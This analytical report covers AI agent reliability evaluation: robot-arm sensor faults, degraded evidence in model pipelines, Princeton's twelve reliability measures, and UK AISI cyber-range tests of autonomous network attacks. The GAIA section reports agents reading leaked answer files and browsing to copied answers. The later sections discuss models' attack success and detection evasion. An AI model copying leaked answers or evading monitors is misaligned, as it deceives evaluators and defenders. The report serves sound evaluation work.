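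Outdated images are far more harmful to a controller that keeps using camera images as it moves. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions directly into arm movements. In simulation, one of these models, π0.5, succeeded in 95% of runs with working cameras. It never succeeded when the wrist camera's image froze at the start, but it succeeded in 69% of runs when the image froze only after the gripper had closed on the object. A fault's effect can therefore depend heavily on the stage at which it occurs, which a test with a single injection point would miss. On a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in all ten runs with working cameras and in none when the wrist image was frozen from the start.

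The tie under grip slip was also close to inevitable. The shared seed made the block slip in the same runs for both planners, and neither planner could look again and pick up a dropped block. *VLCP* (2026) describes a robot system whose model rewrites its control program during the task. It reports that replanning turned many failed first grasps into eventual successes, while a version that never looked again could not recover from any. An agent that could look again and retry might have beaten Alpha's scripted planner under the same slips.

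The slip settings have a smaller discrepancy. The formula, 0.10 + 0.85 × I, gives probabilities of 38%, 66% and 95%, but Joy lists 27%, 52.5% and 86.5%. The block slipped in two, three and four runs out of five, which fits either set.

With unreachable targets, both planners scored zero but failed differently. At medium intensity, the scripted planner left the block 22 cm from the center of the zone, and the language model left it 32 cm away. The safety monitor recorded incidents for the language model at all three intensities and for the scripted planner only at the highest. Suh and colleagues also found that low success rates can hide differences in how a robot fails. With a black wrist image, π0.5 succeeded in 21% of runs and disturbed other objects in 5%. With a frozen image, it succeeded in 0% and disturbed other objects in 43%.

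Even the tie on pass or fail depends on how success is defined. Joy gives the zone's radius as 5 cm in the task description and 18 cm in the safety monitor's specification. At low intensity, the scripted planner's blocks ended up 17.9 cm from the center and the language model's 18.4 cm. With the larger radius, five trials that both planners failed would have been passes for the scripted planner alone.

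The repeated runs added little information, because all five runs in each group ended at the same distance to the nearest millimeter. The block started in the same place, the physics had no random element, and the model was set to choose its most likely answer every time. The five runs were effectively one run repeated, so the usual confidence interval for zero successes in five, 0 to 43%, does not apply. More seeds would help only if they changed something that could affect the result, such as the block's starting position.

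Alpha uses one task and one small model, so it can show how particular faults affect this setup, but not how robust language-model planners are in general.

### Valid output from bad evidence

Alpha's validator can catch a missing field, but a plan with every field filled in may still be based on bad information. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) studies this problem in a chain of language-model calls. Rahman uses "evidence-state reliability" to mean whether the evidence reaching a stage is complete, grounded in its source, consistent and usable enough for that stage's job.

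Rahman took 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies and prepared four versions of each: the original evidence, a compressed summary that lost details, a version with required items missing, and one with conflicting information added. The model GLM-5.2 processed every version in three stages. It made a decision, audited the decision and the evidence, and tried to resolve any problem in an escalation stage.

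With the original evidence, between 42% and 52% of outputs had a valid format, depending on the stage. With degraded evidence, the share rose at every stage, to between 53% and 88%, although the increases for missing evidence could be due to chance. Stage success fell from 42–52% to zero in all nine combinations of stage and type of degradation. A developer who monitored only the format would have thought the system was improving.

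The zero success rates with degraded evidence do not necessarily mean the model performed badly, because it could score a failure by correctly reporting that the evidence was too poor to use. Rahman counted a stage as successful if the output had a valid format and the model itself gave a positive verdict in a field called "validity judgment". No independent person checked the answers. Every output in a valid format had a positive verdict with the original evidence, and none did with degraded evidence. The audit stage reported degraded evidence in all 141 of its valid outputs on degraded cases. Under Pan, Hong and Xie's proposed definition of failure, noticing this and passing the case to a person would count as reliable behavior.

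The escalation stage recovered none of the 112 degraded cases for which it produced valid output. Rahman did not test whether it would have done better with a way to retrieve the missing evidence, or with a human reviewer.

The results with the original evidence also show that the overall success rate need not equal the product of the stage rates. The three stage rates, 51%, 52% and 42%, multiply to 11%, but 17 of the 60 cases (28%) passed all three stages. Rahman ran each stage on every case, including those that had failed earlier, so these are not conditional rates. Some cases were probably easier to format correctly at every stage.

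### Adding a baseline to a stage-wise profile

A stage-by-stage profile shows where runs fail, and a matched baseline helps show which of those failures the agent caused. Alpha's results can be divided into two stages: producing a plan that the control software accepts, and carrying out that plan.

| Stage | Scripted planner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plan accepted | 75/75 (100%) | 60/75 (80%) |
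| Block placed, given an accepted plan | 48/75 (64%) | 33/60 (55%) |

The language model's lower success rate after the control software has accepted its plans comes entirely from which runs reached the second stage. The 15 runs that the language model lost to corruption contained no physical fault, so they were easy for the scripted planner. On the 60 runs where both planners reached the second stage, each succeeded 33 times. Conditional success rates for two controllers are comparable only on the same runs, and evaluators can select those runs when the trials are matched.

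Both planners failed in the other 27 of those 60 runs, but some of these failures may have been avoidable with a better baseline planner. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated damaged joints in a robot arm. With one joint locked, every controller they tested scored zero, and many of the tasks had become physically impossible. Extra friction left the tasks possible, but π0.5's average success rate fell from 97% to 61% at the lowest of the raised friction levels. A small added module that corrected its movements brought the rate back up to 67%. Some of the failures under friction were therefore avoidable, but comparing two equally limited controllers would not have revealed this.

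Testers can also keep the agent the same and change the software around it. In a second experiment by Jedlicki and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra chose skills from a list, and a program with access to the simulator's hidden data carried them out. On a task that involved pressing a button and picking up highlighted objects, Astra succeeded in 14 of 50 runs. The instructions wrongly stated that the gripper reopens after pressing the button, so Astra kept pressing it. With a note correcting the error, Astra succeeded in all 50 runs. An ordinary profile would have attributed the original failures to Astra rather than to the instructions.

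The older GPT-4o, tested on the same 50 cases, improved only from 20 to 24 successes with the same note, so most of its failures had some other cause.

Rahman's experiment could use experienced complaint handlers who receive the same degraded evidence as a matched baseline. If they also declined to decide, the problem would be the evidence. If they reached sound decisions in some of the cases, the model would have failed in those cases.

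## Twelve reliability measures for customer-service and research agents

A stage-wise profile shows where in a task an agent fails. Researchers at Princeton University measure other aspects of its behavior, such as whether it gets the same result when it repeats a task and whether it can handle a customer's request when the wording changes. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, introduced the measures in February 2026, and the group revised them in June. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the current scores for agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

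Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time, and robust if it still works when conditions change. It is predictable if its confidence matches its results, and safe if its failures are rare and mild. They split these dimensions into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. They fixed the list before running any experiments so that the results could not influence the choice.

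| Dimension | Measure | What a high score means | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | Runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Runs use them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Successful runs cost about the same | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Tool failures do little harm | 0.81–1.00 |
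| | Environment | Changed data formats do little harm | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Paraphrased instructions do little harm | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier-based score | Confidence is close to the actual result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
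| | Harm severity | Violations are mild when they happen | 0.39–0.88 |

### The tasks and the runs

The group used two existing benchmarks. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service representative, and another language model plays a customer who wants, for example, an earlier flight. The agent must follow the airline's rules while it searches and changes a database. A run passes if the database ends in the correct state. GAIA tests research assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. A run passes if the final answer matches the correct one.

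The Princeton group used 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because they contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. In other runs, the group gave the agent five paraphrases of each instruction, injected tool faults with probability 0.2 per call, or changed the format of the data. It did not test deliberate attacks.

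The group turned off random sampling in models that allowed it, so those models always chose the most likely next word. Runs still varied because busy servers process the same request with tiny numerical differences. Many deployed agents use more random settings, so the scores may overestimate their consistency.

Each benchmark used one scaffold, so the scores describe a model in that scaffold and could change with another. The small number of airline tasks also makes the scores on them less precise. If an agent always passes 80% of such tasks and always fails the rest, its score on a sample of 26 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, however many times it repeats the tasks.

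### Measuring consistency

For each task, outcome consistency is

C = (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p̂(1 − p̂), which is never more than 1/4. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), which equals (2p̂ − 1)².

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five pass or all five fail, 0.36 if four agree, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 60%. One always passes the same 60% of tasks, so its consistency is 1. The other passes three of its five runs on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. Pass^k would also distinguish these agents.

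The February version of this formula used an estimate of variance that, for five runs, was 25% too large for this purpose. Any mixed result then produced a negative score, which the software replaced with zero, so four successes in five scored no better than three. Several readers reported the error, and Princeton corrected it. Rabanser and colleagues' original range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency therefore cannot be compared with the range of 0.55 to 0.87 in the table.

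The corrected formula still gives scores that are slightly too high, because five runs sometimes agree by chance. A task that an agent passes exactly half the time should score 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2. The group chose to describe the observed runs rather than estimate what more runs would show.

An agent can also score high on consistency by failing every time. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists two agents that both score 0.84 for outcome consistency, one with an accuracy of 12.9% and the other with 79.2%. The group finds that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. But some of the smaller models' consistency may come from tasks they always fail.

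The agents tended to choose similar actions in varying order. Scores for the mix of actions ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for their order from 0.58 to 0.78. Some gap is expected, since two runs with the same order always have the same mix, but not vice versa. The variation can still cause problems. If a coding agent sometimes edits a file before running the tests and sometimes after, its work is harder to review and undo, even when the final code is correct.

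Costs also varied, especially on GAIA. The group measures this variation only among successful runs, so an agent that gives up early does not appear cheap.

### Tool faults and paraphrases

Fault robustness is the accuracy with injected faults divided by the normal accuracy:

R = accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 20% to 18%. The score is capped at 1, even if results happen to be better when faults occur.

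The faults included timeouts, server errors, rate limits and incomplete data. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 on this measure, and Rabanser and colleagues concluded that most models handle real technical failures well.

The test was probably milder than a fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the group's pseudocode, the fault injector retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. If the software works as the pseudocode describes, the share of calls that return a fault to the agent is

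0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1%.

In a run with ten tool calls, the agent would then have a 19% chance of meeting at least one fault, compared with 89% without the automatic retries. As with the sensor lag in Joy's robot-arm test, the setting overstates how many faults reached the agent. The high scores may reflect the retries as much as the models' own ability to recover.

The group calculated the other two robustness measures in the same way. To test environment robustness, it renamed fields and changed formats, for example by writing a departure time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00. Most agents handled these changes well too, although the test covered only a small part of what can change when a company updates its software.

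Paraphrasing caused more trouble. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote the instructions to include the kinds of typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that ordinary users write. Only two of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or more, and on GAIA the scores ranged from 0.66 to 1. The newest models generally did somewhat better than older ones.

The group suggests that paraphrasing does less harm on τ-bench because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the mistake. Some paraphrases may also have lost a detail that the agent needed. The group told GPT-4o to keep all the information, but the automatic clean-up removed only stray formatting and very short texts.

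### Whether an agent knows when it is wrong

After each task, the group asked the agent how confident it was in its answer, from 0 to 100. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that confidence, written as a fraction, and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The group subtracts it from 1 so that higher is better:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)².

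Suppose two agents each succeed on seven tasks out of ten. The first reports 70% confidence on every task, so its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 and it scores 0.79. The second reports 95% on the tasks it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong, so its average squared error is about 0.03 and it scores 0.97.

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers a person should check. Discrimination separately measures how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

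Calibration has improved a lot in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. The most accurate of the 15 agents, with an average accuracy of 80%, had a discrimination score of only 0.54. A company that sent this agent's least confident cases to human staff would catch few of the agent's mistakes.

A more accurate agent can get a higher Brier-based score without better discrimination between its successes and failures. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75. One that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.95, although it is no better at recognizing its own failures.

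### Safety and why it is separate

The safety measure used GPT-4o to check each run's record for broken rules and other errors. On τ-bench, the rules included charging and refunding the right amounts, checking customers' identities, making only authorized changes and resisting pressure for exceptions. Financial errors were the most common violation. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones.

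The group combines the frequency and severity of violations:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

A task's worst violation determines its weight, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Suppose an agent breaks rules in 10 of 100 tasks, eight at low severity and two at high. The average severity is (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.4, and the safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. An agent with violations in four of 100 tasks, all of high severity, also scores 0.96. A company that cannot tolerate serious violations would need the counts for each severity level as well as the score.

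The weights also understate some harms. GPT-4o rated errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the scoring formula treats these ratings as medium. Nine of the 15 agents still scored below 0.5 for harm severity, so their average violation was worse than medium. GPT-4o is also older and less capable than the newest agents it judged, and may have missed some of their errors.

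The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The group leaves safety out because averaging could hide rare but serious failures, and because it is still working on how to measure safety. The agent with the lowest compliance score broke a rule in about two-thirds of its airline tasks, but its safety score was still 0.77 because GAIA offers few opportunities to break a rule and milder violations count for less in the formula. Including safety as a fourth equal part would have raised this agent's overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.71.

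### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

The Princeton group found that accuracy rose steadily across models released over about two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's reliability as 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, where its consistency was only 0.61.

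How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on the scale. The least accurate agent had an accuracy of 17% and a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate had 80% and 0.85, a difference of 63 percentage points in accuracy and 0.16 in reliability. Measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, the most accurate agent had about a quarter of the least accurate agent's errors and about half its unreliability. Reliability lags on both scales, but halving unreliability is a nontrivial improvement.

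Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, its progress is not necessarily slow. If the trend continued in a straight line from February 2026, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

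Benchmark errors affected some reliability measures more than others. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. When the group removed those tasks, accuracy rose, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

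The formulas help explain this pattern. If an agent is 90% confident in a correct solution but the answer key is wrong, its squared error is 0.81 instead of 0.01, so the agent appears overconfident. Outcome consistency can stay the same. If the wrong key turns five successes into five failures, for example, the score is 1 in both cases.

GAIA had the opposite problem, since agents could find the answers. The group found three weaknesses in its scaffold:

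- The agent could open the folder containing each task's data file, which included the correct answer.
- The paths to attached files contained the name of the benchmark, which revealed that the agent was taking a test.
- The agent could browse to websites that hosted copies of the answers, and in many cases it did.

The group removed the answers and the name and blocked the common websites, but an agent may still find another copy. An agent that copies an answer tends to be accurate, consistent and justifiably confident, so such leaks can inflate reliability scores as well as accuracy.

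The group also found that the scaffold failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. Failing a task five times for this reason would count as perfect outcome consistency. An earlier τ-bench scaffold had also leaked answers. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page explains that the university removed that scaffold's results from its leaderboard in December 2025 because the scaffold's worked examples included test tasks.

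### Would higher accuracy be enough?

One objection to separate reliability measures is that a sufficiently accurate agent will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can report full confidence without ever being wrong.

The Princeton group accepts that this holds at perfect accuracy but argues that current agents are far from it. Below that level, two agents can have the same accuracy even though one fails on a known set of tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unattended agents in high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern. At a thousand tasks a day, that range runs from one failure a day to one every hundred days.

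The mathematics of outcome consistency partly supports the objection. If an agent's accuracy is a, its average consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, consistency can range from 0.36 to 1, so it is worth measuring, but at 99% it is at least 0.96, so a developer learns little more from measuring it.

No such limit applies to robustness or severity. An agent could succeed on 99% of tasks with the original instructions but only 80% when the instructions are paraphrased. It could also fail only one task in a hundred but delete a customer's records when it does. The case for separate measures is therefore strongest for robustness and severity, which ordinary accuracy does not cover.

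How much reliability an agent needs also depends on its job. Rabanser and colleagues allow lower scores for a coding assistant whose work a person reviews than for an agent that acts alone. For some tools, consistency is even undesirable. A perfectly consistent writing assistant, for example, would produce the same story every time.

In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues did not think that agents based on language models were on track to reach 99.9% reliability. The tracker does not yet have the data to test that forecast on the latest models. In late November it still listed the same 15 agents, the newest of which used a Google model from May, and had no scores for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmarks are also too small to test the forecast. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, but five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks provide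 only 130 runs, which are not independent.

### Two related benchmarks

*ReliabilityBench* also combines repeated runs, rewording and injected faults. It tested two 2024 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 simulated office, travel, support and shopping tasks. Rewording the instructions and adding distractions reduced Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. This fits Princeton's finding about paraphrases, although each task ran only twice in each setting.

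Unlike the Princeton test, *ReliabilityBench* found that faults did about as much harm as rewording. The faults reduced success by 7.5 points for a simple agent and 10 points for one that also reviewed its own mistakes. The benchmark's fault injector affected about 17.5% of tool calls and had no automatic retries, which may explain why the two tests' results differed.

The benchmark compared types of fault in separate runs and identified rate limits as the most harmful. Agents passed 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 21% of the time, even if the runs were independent.

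*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, including some from 2024, on 396 tasks of varying length in coding, web research and document processing. It did not test the proprietary models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. With a standard scaffold, the average success rate was 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52% on those that take two hours or more.

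The effect depended heavily on the type of work. The average share of a task completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in coding but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes to process need only four to eight tool calls, so human working time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

The ranking of the models also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 95%, but came fourth on the longest, at 67%. A developer who tested only short tasks might have chosen the wrong model for long ones.

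Khanal and colleagues also found that results varied more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, with the largest rise in variance for the strongest models. They interpret a large rise as a sign of capability. Most of it follows from the success rates, because a pass-or-fail result varies most when the rate is near 50%. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded 93.9% of the time on shorter tasks and 83.2% on longer ones. For these rates, the variance formula p(1 − p) gives a 2.4-fold increase, and the measured increase was 2.6-fold. The ratio of the two variances therefore adds little information beyond the success rates. Princeton's measures have a similar weakness where they depend on accuracy.

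The choice of scaffold also mattered. Khanal and colleagues gave the models a notepad for recording observations during a task. On long tasks, the notepad did not clearly improve any of the ten models and made six worse. Princeton used only one scaffold per benchmark, so readers cannot tell from its scores how much they depend on that choice.

### Profiles by dimension and by stage

A profile by dimension shows which changes in conditions affect an agent, but not which stage of the task they affect. For example, the refund agent's stages succeed 95%, 80% and 95% of the time, for an overall rate of 72%. If the overall rate fell to 54% when customers used informal language, the agent's prompt robustness would be 54/72 = 0.75, which shows that wording matters. Measuring the stages again with the same informal requests might show that success in identifying the customer had fallen from 95% to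 71% while the other two rates were unchanged, so the developer would know which stage to fix.

A stage-wise profile from ordinary runs would have missed this problem and pointed to the order search, which is the weakest stage under normal conditions but is unrelated to the drop. Stage success rates also don't show how an agent's failures are spread across orders, which repeated runs of the same orders would show. They don't measure the agent's confidence or the harm a failure does either, so the evaluator would have to record both at each stage.

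Khanal and colleagues' partial scores are closer to a stage-wise profile because each task is divided into three to six subtasks with different weights. In one coding task, finding the cause of a slow database query is worth 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that finds the cause and fixes it but fails the other two subtasks scores 0.60, while an ordinary test would record a failure.

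Separate results for each subtask are more useful than a single partial score, which can still leave it unclear where an agent failed. A score of 0.80 on this task could mean that either of the last two subtasks was missing. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. For those runs, a developer would need to look at how the agent begins a long task, and would not learn this from its overall success rate or consistency score.

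## Simulated network attacks at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how far an agent can get through a simulated cyberattack when told to carry one out. A high success rate in these tests is a warning, unlike in tests of agents that handle refunds or robots that make deliveries. AISI records progress step by step, although its headline figures are averages.

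AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent exploits a weakness in one system to find hidden data. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, where the agent has to link many steps. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by an AISI researcher, describes ranges as close copies of the systems that testers care about. An agent may have to backtrack, or use something it found in one part of the network to make progress in another.

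Success on isolated tasks does not guarantee success on a range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview always completed the six longest isolated tasks, each estimated to take a human expert at least eight hours. It finished AISI's main range, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

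The main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and tries to take control of all of it. AISI's experts built a 32-step path through the range and marked some of these steps as milestones. An agent's score is the number of steps it completes.

Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The budget is part of the operating conditions, because a model that stops at step 20 might get further with more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so its score is a lower bound on what it can do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of a full run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

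For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI ran the newest models ten times each at the full budget, but several older ones only five times. AISI plots each model's average progress with a shaded band from its worst run to its best.

These bands can make the older models look more consistent than they are, since five runs usually cover a narrower range than ten. If runs are independent, the chance that one more run would fall outside the band is at most 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of runs so far. This upper limit is 18% after ten runs and 33% after five.

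### What an average number of steps hides

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has the most recent detailed figures. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released it in July and updated it in August. By then, four publicly released models with private weights had finished the range. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it once in ten runs.

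The table adds 95% Wilson intervals and, in the last column, an estimate of how far each model got in the runs it did not finish.

| Model | Average steps | Runs finished | Interval for finishing | Average steps in unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | about 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | about 18 |
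| Leading US models, July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 31–83% and 40–89% | about 22 |

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or 220 steps in total. The three finished runs account for 96 of them, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. In those unfinished runs, Mythos Preview got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6, so most of its six-step lead came from the three finished runs. Kimi K3 had a slightly higher average than Opus 4.6 only because of its one complete run. The last row assumes that the average of 28.5 covers the same two models that finished six and seven times.

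Even the corrected averages do not show where runs ended. An average of 16 steps could mean that every run stopped at step 16, or that half stopped at the start and half finished. The first pattern would suggest that there is one obstacle the model cannot pass, while the second would suggest that the agent is already dangerous half the time.

When steps come in a fixed order, the average is the sum of the shares of runs that complete each step:

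average steps = P(completes step 1) + P(completes step 2) + … + P(completes step 32).

Many different sets of 32 shares have the same sum. A stage-wise profile would distinguish them, though ten runs are too few to measure the later steps well.

AISI's charts of progress against tokens recover some of this information. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a curve cannot show whether a model lacks the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Giving the model a hint where it stalls, as Shao and colleagues did in their simulated network task, could show which it lacks.

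Other tests suggest that success on the range depends more on persistence than on writing new exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 still finished "The Last Ones" once.

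### Ten runs and a determined attacker

The newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 in April. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence of improvement.

Zero successes in a few runs are also weak evidence that a model cannot succeed. If a model never finishes in ten runs, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, according to the zero-failure formula applied to successes instead of failures. Lowering this bound to 1% would take 299 runs without a success, which would cost about $25,000 at the price of an Opus 4.6 run.

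An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, so pass@k measures the danger better than pass^k. An agent that finishes 30% of its runs would succeed at least once in five independent runs with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%.

This calculation depends on every run starting from the same state, as AISI's runs on the range do. On a real company's network, a failed attack may alert the owner, who then changes passwords or fixes the weakness. Pass@k is more realistic for an attacker who makes one attempt on each of many similar companies.

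### "Cooling Tower" and the steps no run reached

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, which might have suggested that the model could break into office networks but not industrial ones.

AISI warned against this conclusion because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range and never reached the industrial part. When no run reaches a stage, its conditional success rate is zero successes divided by zero attempts, which is undefined. A profile should leave that entry blank, because a defender who saw 0% might wrongly conclude that the industrial controls had stopped the attack.

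The warning proved useful in May, when the newer version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 runs. A conclusion based on the April result would already have been out of date. The May result does not prove that the April version could have handled the industrial stages, since the two versions differ.

Testers can measure the later stages sooner by starting some runs past the obstacle, with the earlier steps already done. As with other prepared starting points, though, the resulting success rate may be too high. An attacker could do something similar. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same system.

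### What AISI was willing to claim

AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's three complete runs that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once it had access to the network. One complete run is enough to show that an agent can do something under the test conditions, and AISI and CAISI made the same claim about Kimi K3 from its single success. Even seven complete runs out of ten give only a rough estimate of how often an agent would succeed.

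Each qualification in AISI's claim matches something that the range leaves out. The agent starts inside the network, so the results don't measure whether it could break in. The designers built in a path to full control, which a real network may not have. Nobody is watching for intruders, the range lacks much of the security software that companies use, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

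Alarms could make a large difference in an attack with many steps. Suppose that each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of triggering a response that ended the attack, whatever else happened. An agent that finishes 30% of its runs without alarms would then finish

0.30 × 0.95^32 ≈ 6%.

If the chance per step were 1%, it would finish about 22%. A range without alarms supplies no value for this chance.

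Subtracting a penalty for alarms afterwards would not solve the problem either, because an agent that had no reason to be quiet during the test might behave differently if alarms mattered. It might succeed nearly as often, or become so cautious that it ran out of tokens. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

A failure on an undefended range can be stronger evidence than a success, because an agent that cannot complete an attack when nobody resists is unlikely to complete it against defenders. This holds only if the testers gave the agent a good scaffold and enough tokens. AISI used a large token budget, but the models' scores were still rising when they reached its limit.

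### Tests with defenses

In April, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and live incident response. It repeated the plan in May, but its July and August results still came from a range without defenders. AISI's blog posts through late October 2026 include no results from a defended range.

Other testers have added some defenses. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of simulated networks, includes protective software on individual machines. Leading models sometimes got past it but left warning signs a defender could have noticed. Their results varied a lot from run to run, and they had trouble with long sequences of steps after breaking in.

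*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how a test without defenses can miss an important difference between a model's skill at attacking and its skill at evading detection. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on individual challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% in network attacks, up from 94% for Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. In evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

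These results suggest that progress on "The Last Ones" could overstate progress against a well-defended company, at least for these two models. The range also has little room left to measure improvement, because the best models already finish seven in ten runs. AISI expects that undefended ranges will no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

### When a judge misreads a completed stage

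A count of completed steps is only as reliable as the check that decides whether each step is complete. In a network attack, a command can run without an error and still fail to gain the access that the next step requires.

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun et al., 2026) examines this problem in a system that tries to move from one machine to another in a simulated company network. A language model plans each action, and software carries it out. The same model then acts as the validator, comparing the output of the action it planned with a success criterion and deciding whether the agent should continue, try again or stop.

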